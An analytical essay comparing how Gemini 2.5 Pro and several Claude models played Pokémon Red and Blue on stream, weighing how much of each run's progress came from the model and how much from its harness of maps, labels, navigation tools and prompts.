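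The paper calls the third pattern "agent panic". When the team was low on health or power points (which limit how often a Pokémon can use its moves), Gemini's reasoning repeatedly said that it had to heal or leave the dungeon at once. Its play often got worse at the same time. For stretches it did not use the pathfinding agent at all, even though a quick way out would have been most useful then. Viewers on Twitch learned to recognise these episodes.

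PC Gamer compared this to the sweaty palms of a child watching a health bar run down. The paper more cautiously writes that the model "simulates" panic. The correlation it reports could have other causes. A team usually runs low on health deep inside a dungeon, where navigation is hard anyway. The repeated warnings may also have displaced the rest of the model's reasoning. In either case, the episodes show a limit of any harness that leaves the choice of tools to the model, because the tools don't help if the model forgets to use them.

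### Where the saved time came from

The two runs compare as follows.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp 03-25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 |
| Harness | Changed during play | Fixed |
| First Pokémon | Squirtle | Squirtle |
| Hours | 813 | 406.5 |
| Steps | About 106,500 | 36,801 |
| Average time per step | About 27 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| Attempts at the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
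| Seafoam Islands | Avoided | Crossed |

The number of steps fell by almost two thirds, though the first run's count is only approximate because the stream's counter was not running for roughly the first 48 hours. Hours fell by less, so Gemini took longer per step on average in the second run. It may have reasoned for longer or called the pathfinding agent more often, or the newer version may have been slower. *Gemini 2.5* treats hours as the better measure for comparing runs, but they depend on the speed of Google's servers as well as how well the model plays.

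Gemini also took a harder route to Cinnabar Island in the second run. Instead of the easy sea route it had used in the first, it went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor cave where the player has to drop boulders through holes to block fast currents. The paper describes the cave as probably the most difficult dungeon in the game.

The finished harness may not account for the whole saving. The first run had no pathfinding agent for the first 17 of its 35 days and no boulder agent until Victory Road, while the second run had both from the start. But Google had also released a new version of the model in the meantime, and Zhang had added the prompt about being a new player and made some minor improvements to the harness. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, he would have needed at least two more runs, one with the old version in the finished harness and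 one with the new version in the old harness. At the pace of these runs, that might have taken another two months.

Luck may also account for a good part of the difference. Gemini took 17 attempts at the Safari Zone in the first run, including the one that failed because of a full bag, and five in the second. It almost certainly had the pathfinding agent for all of them, because the hideout normally comes before the Safari Zone in the game, so having the tool does not explain the improvement. Zhang may have refined the prompts between the runs, the newer version may have been better at planning, or Gemini may have been luckier.

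Not everything went better in the second run. Gemini trained its team less and then needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. After losing, it spent hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight to the last building. It also bought Full Heal to restore its team's health, but that item only cures conditions such as poison. When someone asked Gemini directly what Full Heal does, it answered correctly.

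Events within the first run are better evidence of the harness's effect than the total times are. In the hideout, Gemini was stuck on one maze even after a direct instruction, but the same model got through the same maze once it had the pathfinding agent. The best evidence of the model's effect is a separate set of runs in which different Gemini models played with the same harness and the same first Pokémon, Charmander. The paper found a strong effect, with 2.5 Flash needing more actions than 2.5 Pro to reach the same points in the game. But Flash and Pro differ much more than two versions of Pro released six weeks apart. The harness therefore probably accounts for more of the saved time than the new version does, though the two runs aren't enough to measure either effect.

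The second run did show that Gemini could finish the game with one fixed version of the harness, without Zhang rescuing it. After the first win, one could still argue that Gemini had finished only because he kept rescuing it, or that his later changes had broken something that worked earlier, so that no single version could complete the game.

However, Zhang tested the harness on the same game he had used to develop it. The harness contained no walkthrough, but it had a tool for arrow mazes because Gemini had got stuck in one, and a tool for boulder puzzles because Victory Road is full of them. A game with other kinds of puzzle would have been a harder test.

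## Claude and Gemini side by side in 2025: what maps, labels and navigation tools changed

On 18 April 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads work on Google's developer platform, AI Studio, announced on X that Gemini had earned its fifth badge in Pokémon Blue. Gemini first finished the game two weeks later. TechRadar's *Google Gemini and Claude are competing on Twitch* reproduces the post, in which Kilpatrick added that the next best model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had only three badges, "though with a different agent harness".

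A day later, Bradshaw compared the two runs in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. After about 68,000 steps, Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude was after about 215,000. Bradshaw concluded that the results weren't enough to tell which model was better, because the two had played under different conditions.

### What the step counts leave out

Claude's 215,000 steps include a stall of roughly 500 hours. It had picked up Flash, its latest milestone, at about 118,000 steps and had made no progress since. According to *Research Notes*, which a friend of Bradshaw's published anonymously on 21 April, Claude spent the stall walking into Mt. Moon, getting stuck, using the move Dig to return to the start and trying again, more than 100 times. Each hour of the stall improved Gemini's ratio, regardless of what Gemini was doing.

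Gemini's count was also too low, because the counter on its stream was off for roughly the first 48 hours. At Gemini's later pace, it would have taken about 7,000 steps in that time. With those steps added and Claude's count stopped at Flash, Gemini had taken nearly two thirds as many steps as Claude, rather than one third. The stall was a real failure and should count against Claude, but the headline ratio combines how fast a model advances with how long it has been stuck.

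The ratio is different again when measured in hours. Gemini needed about 500 hours to earn its fifth badge. Claude had taken about 97,000 steps in its last 500 hours, and at that pace 215,000 steps would take around 1,100 hours, so Gemini had used a little under half the time. The two models' step counts may not have measured the same thing, since *Gemini 2.5* cautions that other projects may allow more or fewer button presses per action.

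Gemini was ahead on all of these measures. When someone on Reddit asked Zhang why Gemini was doing so much better than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

One commenter under Bradshaw's post objected that it refuted a claim nobody had made, since Kilpatrick had not called the streams a rigorous test. The commenter also thought that getting this far with a fairly light harness was a win for any model, which is reasonable regardless of how Claude was doing. But Kilpatrick did mention the rival's badge count, which invites readers to compare the models, and most readers will remember five badges against three better than the caveat.

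Neither developer had published his full harness, so outsiders could not compare the prompts or the code. Four differences are fairly well documented, though.

| Difference | Ability it replaces | Which model it helped more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's labels for each type of tile | Recognising objects in the picture | Gemini |
| Gemini's text minimap | Remembering the layout of a place | Gemini |
| Claude's navigator against Gemini's pathfinding agent | Planning a route | Claude within one screen, Gemini across a map |
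| Gemini's instruction to explore, with a count of visits to each tile | Noticing that a search has become repetitive | Gemini |

### Tile labels

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, puts vision first among the difficulties language models have with games. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, he says a model has to work out "What do these pixels mean?" Both harnesses did part of this work for the models, but only Gemini's labelled each tile by type.

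The difference mattered most at a small tree that Claude had to cut down to continue after its third badge. *Research Notes* suggested that Gemini might have got further than Claude only because it could recognise this tree, though its author had not yet tested whether it could. A commenter pointed out that Zhang's harness labelled such trees, so Gemini didn't need to recognise them. As far as the commenter knew, the Gemini on the stream had never used its vision.

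The same commenter believed that Gemini's vision really was better, because Gemini could sometimes pick out the right tree from a screenshot alone and Claude never could. If that is correct, the label improved Gemini's performance from "sometimes" to "always", and it would have helped Claude even more. Claude had recognised and cut a fairly isolated tree of this kind on the way to the third gym, but it failed when there were many other trees around. A label would therefore probably have got Claude 3.7 Sonnet past this tree, though it's hard to say how much further.

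Sometimes a model needs much less than a label. Another commenter, who was testing models on FireRed, found that just mentioning an object, such as the red mat at an exit, often helped the model start to notice and use it, even without being told where it was. Labels may work partly by reminding the model what kinds of things to look for. The commenter also thought that a feature of the later games might have saved Claude. In those games, pressing A in front of a tree that can be cut brings up an option to cut it. In Red, pressing A does nothing, and the player has to choose the move from a menu.

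### The text minimap

Gemini's minimap replaced the spatial memory that a person builds up while walking around. Claude had to build its own from notes, which were only as accurate as its impressions. In Cerulean City, the way onward leads through a hole in the back wall of a burgled house. According to *Research Notes*, Claude marked this house as explored without visiting the back half, and for days it failed to find the exit. On Gemini's minimap, the back half would have stayed blank until the character went there.

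*Research Notes* reports disappointing results with maps, although the evidence above makes the minimap look like a very large advantage. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on a custom harness, where the models first drew their own maps in text characters. These maps were often nonsense, with inconsistent coordinates and wrong directions. When Claude stood in tall grass in Viridian Forest, a wooded maze before the first gym, it drew an almost solid forest. The harness then supplied a map of walls and open ground from the game's memory, but the models still could not turn it into a usable plan of the area.

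The format seems to have been part of the problem. In a follow-up, *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, ordinary code in the harness drew the map and marked each tile with its distance from the character. A later version replaced the drawing with a list of coordinates, which worked better. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, so two tiles that touch vertically in a drawing can be far apart in that sequence. A list of coordinates avoids this. Zhang's minimap also listed coordinates, in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data.

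The minimap gave Gemini an advantage of unknown size. Claude might have gained less from a map in a worse format, and perhaps even from Zhang's map, because a format that suits one model does not always suit another.

### How far the navigation tools reached

Bradshaw thought Claude had "(arguably) a better pathfinding tool" because its navigator reliably reached any valid tile, while Gemini mostly found its own way and its pathfinding agent could get a route wrong. Zhang similarly writes in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that Gemini has no automatic navigation tool like Claude's.

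A commenter disagreed. Claude could only name tiles on the current screen, so it still needed some idea of where it was going and still had to handle problems such as walking around a wall instead of into it. Gemini's agent could plan a route to a tile halfway across the map. The commenter estimated that Gemini could get through a maze in one or two turns if it had already explored the map, while Claude would take all day. The commenter also didn't think the agent's use of reasoning was much of a handicap, because its prompt named the algorithm to follow.

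Both are right, but about different distances. The character stands near the middle of the screen, so one request to Claude's navigator moves him at most about five tiles in any direction. Within those five tiles, the navigator makes no mistakes and needs no reasoning. But a corridor 50 tiles long takes at least ten requests, and Claude has to choose the next tile correctly each time. The places that stopped the models, such as Mt. Moon and the Team Rocket Hideout, are much larger than one screen. The commenter has the better argument there, at least on ground Gemini had already explored.

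The on-screen navigator may have helped even less than this suggests. *Research Notes* tested the version in Hershey's public code and reports that Claude almost never used it at first. Later Claude used it now and then, and occasionally got past a small obstacle that way. *Research Notes* concludes that the tool's main benefit was making the game go faster for viewers.

Zhang added the pathfinding agent on 14 April, only four days before Kilpatrick's post. Gemini had already reached the third basement floor of the hideout without it, so that part of its lead must have come from the labels, the minimap, the prompts and Gemini itself.

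### Prompts that push the model to explore

*Gemini 2.5* describes Zhang's standing instruction to explore as crucial, and the minimap made that instruction easy to follow. The version of Claude's prompt in *Claude Plays Pokemon* is vaguer, advising Claude to balance exploration with progress and to consider exploring nearby areas when unsure what to do. Claude's only record of visited tiles was what it wrote down itself, so even a firmer instruction would have been hard to follow.

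This replaces the ability to notice that one has been somewhere before and that the approach isn't working. Claude failed to notice this during its hundred trips into Mt. Moon. After even five trips, a person would probably have concluded that the approach was wrong.

The experiments in *Research Notes* suggest that a record of visited tiles is not enough by itself to get a model to explore new ones. When a model had gone too long without progress, the harness drew a blue box on every tile the character had visited. The models mostly ignored the boxes. Claude made better use of them in Viridian Forest once the prompt told it to do a "depth-first search", which means following one branch to its end before backing up to try the next. It made a credible attempt, then lost confidence very close to the exit. In the follow-up version, the harness wrote "CHECK HERE" on every unexplored tile, and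 this helped, though the reason is unclear.

Gemini's instruction and minimap probably worked similarly, each making the other more useful, so their effects are difficult to separate. To separate them, Zhang would have had to run Gemini with the minimap but not the instruction, and vice versa.

The two harnesses also differed in how much they let the model rely on its memory of Pokémon from training. Claude's prompt discouraged this, while Gemini's critic, at least by June, wrote a walkthrough from memory. One commenter under *Research Notes* thought Gemini had got further partly because it had memorised a walkthrough of the whole game, whereas Claude did not know what to do after the third badge. Engadget reports that Claude knew the gym leaders' names and order, but this would be little help with a task like finding a key in a basement. If Gemini did remember more, that was a real difference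 between the models in recall, not planning. Relying on memory also had a drawback, since Gemini spent many hours looking for Tea.

### How a shortcut through a maze can pass for coherence

Navigation aids can also make a model look better at keeping a plan in mind, even though they don't directly help with that. In an example with invented numbers, a model enters a maze to fetch an item from the far side and take it back to a guard in town. Crossing the maze takes 400 steps. The harness summarises the model's recent history every 100 steps, so it does this four times before the character gets out. If each summary has a 90% chance of preserving the errand, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

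Now the same model gets a tool that plans the whole route, and it crosses the maze in two tool calls. Unless the harness happens to summarise during one of those calls, the model comes out with its plan intact. Viewers would see it go straight for the item, whereas without the tool it came out and wandered off. The model and its memory are the same in both runs, and the plan had fewer chances to get lost in the run with the tool, but viewers might well conclude that the player in that run was better at staying on course.

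The result also depends on how often the harness summarises. Claude's did so about every 30 steps, so a 400-step maze would span 13 summaries. If each had a 90% chance of preserving the plan, the plan would survive all 13 only about a quarter of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difference between the harnesses. A summary of 30 steps has less to condense than one of 100 and might preserve more, and both harnesses also stored goals outside the summaries, Claude's in its notes and Gemini's in a separate list. Still, a model that has a goal on record but has forgotten the reasons for it may replace it with a worse one.

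A long maze also fills the model's recent history with wrong turns, which Gemini tended to repeat. The pathfinding agent reasoned in a separate context, so the routes it discarded could be kept out of the main model's history.

A fair comparison of two models' coherence would use tasks that take both a similar number of steps. Training is a good example, since a navigation tool can't shorten the battles. Claude Opus 4 keeping count of 64 training battles was better evidence of coherence than a quick trip through a cave would have been. Gemini's 24 hours of training for its rematch with the second gym leader are good evidence for the same reason.

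### Three models on one harness

The test in *Research Notes* removed most of these confounders by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on substantially the same harness. The author started from the stripped-down code that Hershey had published and kept adding to it, mostly in response to what went wrong:

- They printed grid coordinates on the screenshot, because Claude did not know which tile was which and so used the navigator badly.
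- They gave the models a tool for attaching permanent labels to tiles, for example to note that a tile was a door. Claude then stopped forgetting where the Pokémon Center was. A wrong label, which was rare, could distract it for hundreds of steps.
- They coloured impassable tiles red and passable ones cyan, like the overlay on Claude's stream. The models had kept walking into tables and mistaking open ground for buildings, and even with the colours they sometimes still did.
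- They restored a critic, which ran at each summary and looked for signs that the model was stuck. Now and then it believed one of the model's hallucinations and passed it on, but it helped more often than it hurt.

Some differences between the models' set-ups were unavoidable. Claude received the game-state data as about seven separate pieces of text, while Gemini did better with a single long one. The third model, o3, did not reliably read information returned by a tool call, so the author moved it into a separate message. o3 also used more tokens for reasoning, so the harness had to summarise more often. Identical inputs would have been less fair than these adjustments, because they would have favoured whichever model handled the chosen format best.

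None of the models got very far. Two thousand steps cost about $30 and were typically enough for a model to choose its first Pokémon and reach the next town, or to make a decent attempt at Viridian Forest. The author estimated that getting through Mt. Moon would cost about $1,500 and did not want to pay that much. The author describes the test as a way to find out what helps, and did not race the models to a fixed point.

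All three models had very poor vision. In the opening bedroom, they usually headed for the bed or a potted plant, confidently misidentifying it as the staircase, then wandered for 50 to 70 steps before reaching the real stairs by chance. The harness also had to give the character's location as text, because otherwise the models made one up. Even then, they often rejected the text as wrong until the prompt told them to trust it absolutely. All three also mistook an aide in the first laboratory for Professor Oak, although they had learned in training that the player first meets Oak in the grass outside town.

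The models differed mainly in how they responded to mistakes. Gemini's vision was somewhat better than Claude's. It noticed exit mats and Pokémon Centers more reliably and was slightly better at telling characters apart. But it tended to rely on errors in its own history even when the screen contradicted them. Claude's vision was the worst of the three models, but it was the most likely to stop and recognise that its earlier claims were nonsense, which the author considered perhaps its greatest strength.

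o3 was the most extreme. In its best run it went straight to the staircase, which the author never saw another model do, and its memory of the game's opening was good enough to reach the choice of a first Pokémon almost as fast as possible. But it then recorded the three Poké Balls on the table two tiles too far left, and this error kept it in the laboratory for hundreds of steps. Another time it mistook something else for a Pokémon Center for 800 steps, which cost around $100. A good memory makes this kind of mistake worse because the false fact persists. The author thought o3 might be clearly the best of the three if it could drop such beliefs.

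The author was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude on the same harness. If it was, the reason might be that Gemini, by a fluke, could see a tree that Claude couldn't.

This is some of the earliest evidence that the gap between the streams owed a lot to the harness, but it is weak. The author gives impressions instead of counts, and changed the prompts throughout. All the play came from the opening of the game, which has no arrow mazes or boulder puzzles and gives a model little chance to benefit from better long-range planning. The harness may also have suited Claude, since an Anthropic employee wrote the original code and the author made the first changes while watching Claude play. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of various video games, found a larger difference between the models in more formal testing. With a common set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 on Pokémon Red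 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.9.

*Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, which appeared six days after *Research Notes*, described a version of the harness closer to Zhang's. Besides the text labels and the map drawn by code, it had two navigation tools. One walked the character to any known tile on the map, and the other called a second model to explore without telling it the goal. The critic was told to start by ranking its sources of information, trusting data from the game's memory most, then the model's own knowledge of the game, and its vision hardly at all. According to the post, these changes helped "somewhat" but did not make the models amazing at Pokémon. So having similar aids does not guarantee a run like Gemini's. Zhang had spent weeks fitting his to one model, and the details probably matter a lot.

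### What counts as fair help

Viewers asked Zhang whether the minimap was cheating. He replied that this was subjective, but that he saw it only as a substitute for the mental maps people build. On this view, testing a model without a map handicaps it in a way that has little to do with intelligence.

Bradshaw worried that with too much help, "we're hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses", and thought Pokémon would be a good benchmark only if models could manage it mostly without specialised tools. If a harness contains enough of the solution, the choice of model no longer matters. Another commenter gave the extreme example of PokeBotBad, a program with no language model, which finished the game in 1 hour and 48 minutes in February 2017, faster than any person had at the time.

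In a later discussion of the streams, one participant compared a thin harness to a driving test or a law school admission test, which people take with very little help even if they will have colleagues and tools afterwards. Another replied that leaving out a good harness may be more like testing people with parts of their brain inactive. A practical argument for thick harnesses is that companies using AI usually have developers who notice where a model fails and add special handling, much as Zhang did in his first run.

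Zhang's comparison with mental maps is only partly convincing. People build such maps by looking at the screen, and their maps are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Gemini's minimap was exact and permanent, and the information about each tile came straight from the game's memory, so it replaced both looking and remembering. A map that Gemini drew from the screenshots would have been a closer match, but when *Research Notes* tried this with its three models, the result was mostly nonsense. With the models of early 2025, the realistic choice was between a map better than a person's and no useful map.

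A thin harness also affects which of a model's abilities the results reflect. Claude's harness was fairly thin and left most of the work of reading the screen to Claude, so its results mainly reflected its vision, the weakest of its abilities. Claude had no chance to show any skill it had at planning for later parts of the game. Gemini's harness did most of the screen reading, so its results reveal more about planning and persistence, which are arguably more interesting in a language model.

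*Research Notes* proposes a rule in between. A harness is fair if it works around things the model is "clearly not built for", such as long-term memory and good vision, while the model still does most of the reasoning and makes most of the decisions. Tile labels and the minimap pass fairly easily. The pathfinding agent is a harder case, because Zhang decided what it should do but Gemini did all the reasoning. Claude's navigator may fit the rule worst, since planning a route is reasoning and the navigator does it with ordinary code. It still helped less than the pathfinding agent, because it only reached the edge of the screen, so how well an aid fits the rule doesn't show how much it helped.

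Running different models in the same harness was the obvious way to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. In June 2025, Zhang's list of plans for the stream included comparison runs with another model, "e.g. Claude or o3". Kilpatrick's caveat would have been much weaker if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had still got stuck after three badges in Gemini's finished harness, whereas finishing the game would have shown that Zhang's answer on Reddit was right.

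## Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7: how Claude came to finish Pokémon Red

On the stream, Hershey kept Claude in its own thin harness, with no minimap and a navigator that worked only within the visible screen, so progress had to come mostly from new models. In late 2025, Opus 4.5 became the first Claude model to get past both Erika's gym and the Team Rocket Hideout. Opus 4.6 got through the same part of the game far faster in early 2026, and Opus 4.7 finished the game that May.

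### Opus 4.5 gets through, slowly

Opus 4.5 got stuck at both of the old obstacles before getting past them. It circled Erika's gym for four days, or about 8,000 steps, looking for an open path. It had connected Cut with getting in, so it also tried to cut through the roof. It then left without getting in and went to the hideout, where it was stuck for about 9,000 more steps because it kept missing two arrow tiles right next to the character. When it returned to the gym, it found the tree almost immediately.

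Apart from these two stalls, the early game went well. Opus 4.5 got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, or roughly six hours, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had once spent 78 hours there. The step counts in *A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* show that Opus 4.5 struggled later in the game.

| Part of the game | Steps taken by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Everything before Silph Co. | About 29,000 |
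| Silph Co. | Just over 50,000 |
| Safari Zone | About 8,000 |
| Cinnabar Mansion | About 112,000 |

At the run's average pace, Silph Co. took about two weeks and the mansion about a month.

In Silph Co., 4.5 needed the Card Key, which lies on the ground. But more than any other Claude, it treated items on the ground as worthless. The harness's small text label on the key apparently didn't make clear whether it was an item or a character. 4.5 rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it often dismissed it as an unimportant character. So it searched the same floors again and again until, on one trip, it picked up the key for no obvious reason.

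Opus 4.5 found the mansion much harder than the Safari Zone, which many viewers had expected to be the worst obstacle because its step limit leaves little room for wandering. It searched the Safari Zone fairly systematically and came out with Surf. In the mansion, switches change which corridors are blocked, so a note that a corridor is blocked is true for only one setting. Opus 4.5 could not work out which barriers went with which setting and kept writing down mistakes. It eventually found the key to the gym, again apparently by luck.

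Viewers repeatedly gave up on the run and called for Hershey to step in, but each time Opus 4.5 eventually stumbled on the way forward. Zhang had watched for such stalls in Gemini's first run and changed the harness in response. Opus 4.5 had no such help, but it kept going after two weeks of searching the same office tower, when a person would surely have stopped. It entered Victory Road with all eight badges but made little progress with the boulders. Two weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and Hershey restarted the game.

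### Opus 4.6 saves 50 days, and Opus 4.7 wins

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in 9 days and about 30,000 steps, while 4.5 had needed 59 days. One viewer traced 45 of the 50 days saved to two places, Silph Co. and the mansion, so the six- or sevenfold difference in time may overstate how much better 4.6 was. It had been slower than 4.5 in the early game, and viewers were not sure it was an improvement until it got through those two places.

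The same viewer attributed the pattern to temperament, saying that Opus 4.5 stuck to its original plan more than any other Claude, while 4.6 changed its approach whenever it didn't get quick results. Changing course wastes time on an easy task, where the first idea would have worked, but it can save weeks in a place like Silph Co., where the first idea is wrong. This seems right to me for the two buildings, though the size of the gain is uncertain because, with better luck, 4.5 could have picked up the Card Key on its first day.

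 *A Year Late* describes no new tool for 4.6, so the model probably deserves most of the credit.

4.6 spent months in Victory Road. It solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach until something happened. Each later puzzle had more tiles to try, and 4.6 began to doubt that there was a switch.

Opus 4.7 solved the puzzles and reached the Elite Four, which took it a couple of attempts. After narrowly losing to the Champion, it bought healing items and revives, which restore fainted Pokémon, and used a revive in the final battle. This run's step total is hard to compare with earlier ones because Hershey now let Claude press more buttons in each step.

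*A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* calls 4.7 smarter than 4.5 and 4.6, but attributes the win to gradual improvements that finally added up rather than a great leap. Forecasters seem to have had a similar view. According to a commenter, users of the prediction site Metaculus had since February expected a win in May or June.

### What viewers saw improve

The models' vision improved first. Opus 4.5 had no trouble with the table of three Poké Balls, which had kept o3 in the laboratory for hundreds of steps, and it recognised doors, gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they came into view. Opus 4.7 could make out the small trees, though it did not always realise it could cut them. It could tell which way the arrows in the hideout pointed after zooming in.

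Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, says the model has "substantially better vision" and can see images in greater resolution. Higher resolution alone is unlikely to explain the better play, because a Game Boy screen has only 160 by 144 pixels. Opus 4.7 still made odd mistakes. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out where to use the Card Key.

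Opus 4.7 then noticed that it was stuck. It gave up on the "conveyor belt", did something else, and understood the door when it came back. Opus 4.5 had also solved the gym by leaving and returning, but only after 8,000 steps. Nobody has measured how quickly each model abandons a failing approach, so the evidence for this improvement consists of episodes like these.

Giving up quickly helped 4.7 when it switched tactics within a puzzle, but slowed it down when it left a puzzle that contained everything needed to solve it. A commenter who plotted the raw step data found that 4.7 often entered a dungeon, left to do one or more other tasks, and came back later. When it had difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get Flash. Its harness already marked the walkable tiles in the dark, so the trip didn't help. The commenter thought 4.7 could have solved most of these places one at a time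 and avoided the extra travel.

Opus 4.5's better use of notes is clearest in how it recovered from a mistake. On its first visit to the Safari Zone, it walked past the Gold Teeth, which the player trades for Strength, although it had mentioned them earlier. It could not push boulders without Strength, so it had to go back much later. It followed its stored notes and reached the spot quickly. Missing the Gold Teeth was poor planning, but an earlier Claude might never have recovered from it.

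Opus 4.6 organised its notes better still. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, a guide for developers, contrasts them with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had 31 files after 14,000 steps. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders. One file held lessons from its failures. One lesson was to try every entrance to an arrow maze, because entering on a different row leads to a different destination. Opus 4.6 could apply this rule to mazes it had never seen.

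Finally, the newer models fixated less on the object they expected to find. In the hideout, Opus 4.5 was looking for an elevator that it knew lay to the right. It visited the same spot dozens of times but seemed to notice the arrow tiles on the left, which were the only way forward, fewer than five times. It once mistook a grey wall for the elevator. Opus 4.7 noticed a pocket of the map that was easy to overlook, kept following its notes, and tried the options that 4.5 had missed. It did not succeed on the first attempt, but it was much faster.

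### How one false note can cost days

When the harness summarises the conversation, Claude loses the evidence behind its notes, so it can't easily tell which ones are guesses and which record something it saw.

Silph Co. has eleven floors. Suppose that searching each one takes 400 steps (an illustrative number) and that Claude has wrongly noted that the room with the key is empty. Searching the whole building then takes 4,400 steps, more than a day on the stream, and is bound to fail. Claude may respond by searching the other rooms more carefully, which takes even longer. The actual error in Opus 4.5's run was worse, because it believed that items were worthless and so would dismiss the key in any room.

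*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an extreme case from a different harness. A small model wrote in its notes that all movement directions failed. It then relied on this note over the screen for more than 1,800 steps, until the developer abandoned the run. The developer responded by adding a prompt instruction to treat notes as past guesses.

More cautious notes would help, but they are not always enough. One of 4.6's entries recorded that a basement wall was solid, with the exact stretch of wall and the step at which Claude had confirmed this. Such an entry is easy to recheck, but Claude would still go the wrong way by following it if it had misjudged a single tile.

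Losing a true note can be just as harmful. According to a commenter, Opus 4.6 wrote down what a Victory Road switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then deleted the description while tidying its files.

### What Hershey added and what he removed

Hershey's list of changes for Opus 4.5, which Levine quotes, and the changes that viewers listed for 4.7 give the following picture.

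| Change | In place by | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator treats arrow and teleport tiles as not walkable | Opus 4.5 | Prevents accidental trips across a maze |
| Harness waits for the character to stop spinning before it takes a screenshot | Opus 4.5 | Shows Claude where he ended up |
| Navigator handles Surf and the side entrances of gates | Opus 4.5 | Makes ordinary travel easier |
| Tailored prompts removed | Opus 4.5 | Leaves more for Claude to work out |
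| Zoom tool added | Opus 4.7 | Enlarges part of the screen |
| Stored screenshots added | Opus 4.7 | Gives Claude a visual record |
| Longer button sequences allowed, including repeated presses of A in menus | Opus 4.7 | Saves steps and context |
| Critic, visual hints and general advice removed | Opus 4.7 | Takes away help with mistakes |

The harness changes for Opus 4.5 made the hideout easier, so its success there was not due to the model alone. Claude still lost 9,000 steps there, and labelling the arrow tiles like obstacles may even have made it more likely to dismiss them as walls. Erika's gym is again better evidence of the model's own ability, because none of the listed changes would have helped Claude find the tree.

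The zoom tool seems to have been added because 4.5 and 4.6 had both failed with the switches in Victory Road, though 4.7 could see the switches without zooming. The tool adds no information to the picture, but enlarging an image often helps a language model notice detail. It helped with the arrows in the hideout, but a commenter reports that 4.7 rarely used it in the critical parts of the game.

Stored screenshots helped in at least one small way. In Cerulean City, 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center because it had a blue roof, which marks a shop in later games. Every Claude model makes this mistake at first. When 4.7 then found the real shop, it checked its stored screenshot and worked out that the earlier building had probably been the Center. *A Year Late* doubts that the screenshot tool decided the outcome of the run.

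The commenter thought the longer button sequences had mattered more. Wild Pokémon constantly interrupt the player in Victory Road, and running away from one means pressing A through several messages and menus. If Claude can press only one button per step, a few battles can push the state of a boulder puzzle out of its recent history. With several presses per step, more of the puzzle stays in that history. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

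The removals, however, make it harder to credit the win to the harness as a whole. Opus 4.7 finished without a critic to tell it that it was in a loop, and with less advice than its predecessors had. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had trained 4.7 on Pokémon specifically, since the stream had drawn so much publicity. Another replied that the company would probably have done so sooner, and that the improvement was of the same kind as earlier ones.

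Apparently nobody has run the older models in the newer harness. Hershey could start 4.6 and 4.7 from the same saved game at the entrance to Victory Road, running each with and without the new tools. If 4.6 solved the puzzles with the tools and failed without them, the harness would deserve much more credit than it now gets.

### Could the earlier models see the switches?

How much the new tools mattered depends partly on why 4.5 and 4.6 failed in Victory Road. According to *A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, neither model could see the switches, so both had to push boulders around blindly, and 4.7 won because it could see where the boulders had to go.

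A commenter who had watched the runs disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6, and as far as the commenter remembered 4.5 too, could tell that the switch was a distinct kind of tile and discussed what it might be. Usually 4.6 identified it as floor decoration or as an item, and it showed little interest in items. Sometimes it suggested that the tile was a switch and deliberately pushed a boulder onto it. More often it lost track of what it was doing, went to look at a ladder, or bumped into walls while searching for invisible doors.

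The commenter compared Opus 4.6 with a child playing in the 1990s. Neither knows in advance what a switch looks like, but by this stage of the game the child remembers what items look like and can tell that the switch isn't one. Opus 4.6 had no such memory. Even after checking that the tile was not an item, the model tended to dismiss it, although the one walkable tile that looks different is the obvious place to try a boulder. The commenter therefore blamed reasoning and strategy, and to some extent visual memory.

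For 4.6, the commenter has the better case, because the commenter's account rests on what the model wrote while it played, while *A Year Late* says its author did not follow that run closely. The evidence on 4.5 is thinner. The two sides may also mean different things by "seeing", since a model can notice an unusual tile without recognising it as a switch. Better vision could make that recognition quicker and more certain, so 4.7's improved vision probably did help.

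Reasoning was also a problem for 4.7. In one puzzle, its notes and stored screenshots both recorded a switch to the left, yet it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. This episode also suggests that the stored screenshots may have mattered more than *A Year Late* allows. If 4.6 failed partly because it could not remember what things looked like, a tool that keeps pictures would have helped with that much more than the zoom tool.

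### The missing move

Opus 4.7 was also lucky. Dig, the move Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repeatedly used to leave Mt. Moon, had caused trouble for successive Claude models. Leaving Victory Road resets the boulders, so a model that uses Dig there has to solve the puzzles again.

When 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, its team was full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag, following the sensible habit of discarding things it could not use. This turned out to help, although 4.7 had not planned it.

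Viewers disagreed about how much the lack of Dig mattered. One thought 4.7 was lucky not to have it, because that saved it from losing a lot of progress. Another thought Dig would only have wasted time, because 4.7 had written good notes on the boulder puzzles and solved each of them several times, even when it didn't need to. Those repeat solutions are fairly strong evidence that 4.7 could have recovered from a reset. But 4.7 was unusually quick to abandon dungeons, and Dig would have made that easier. With Dig, it would probably still have finished the game, but later.

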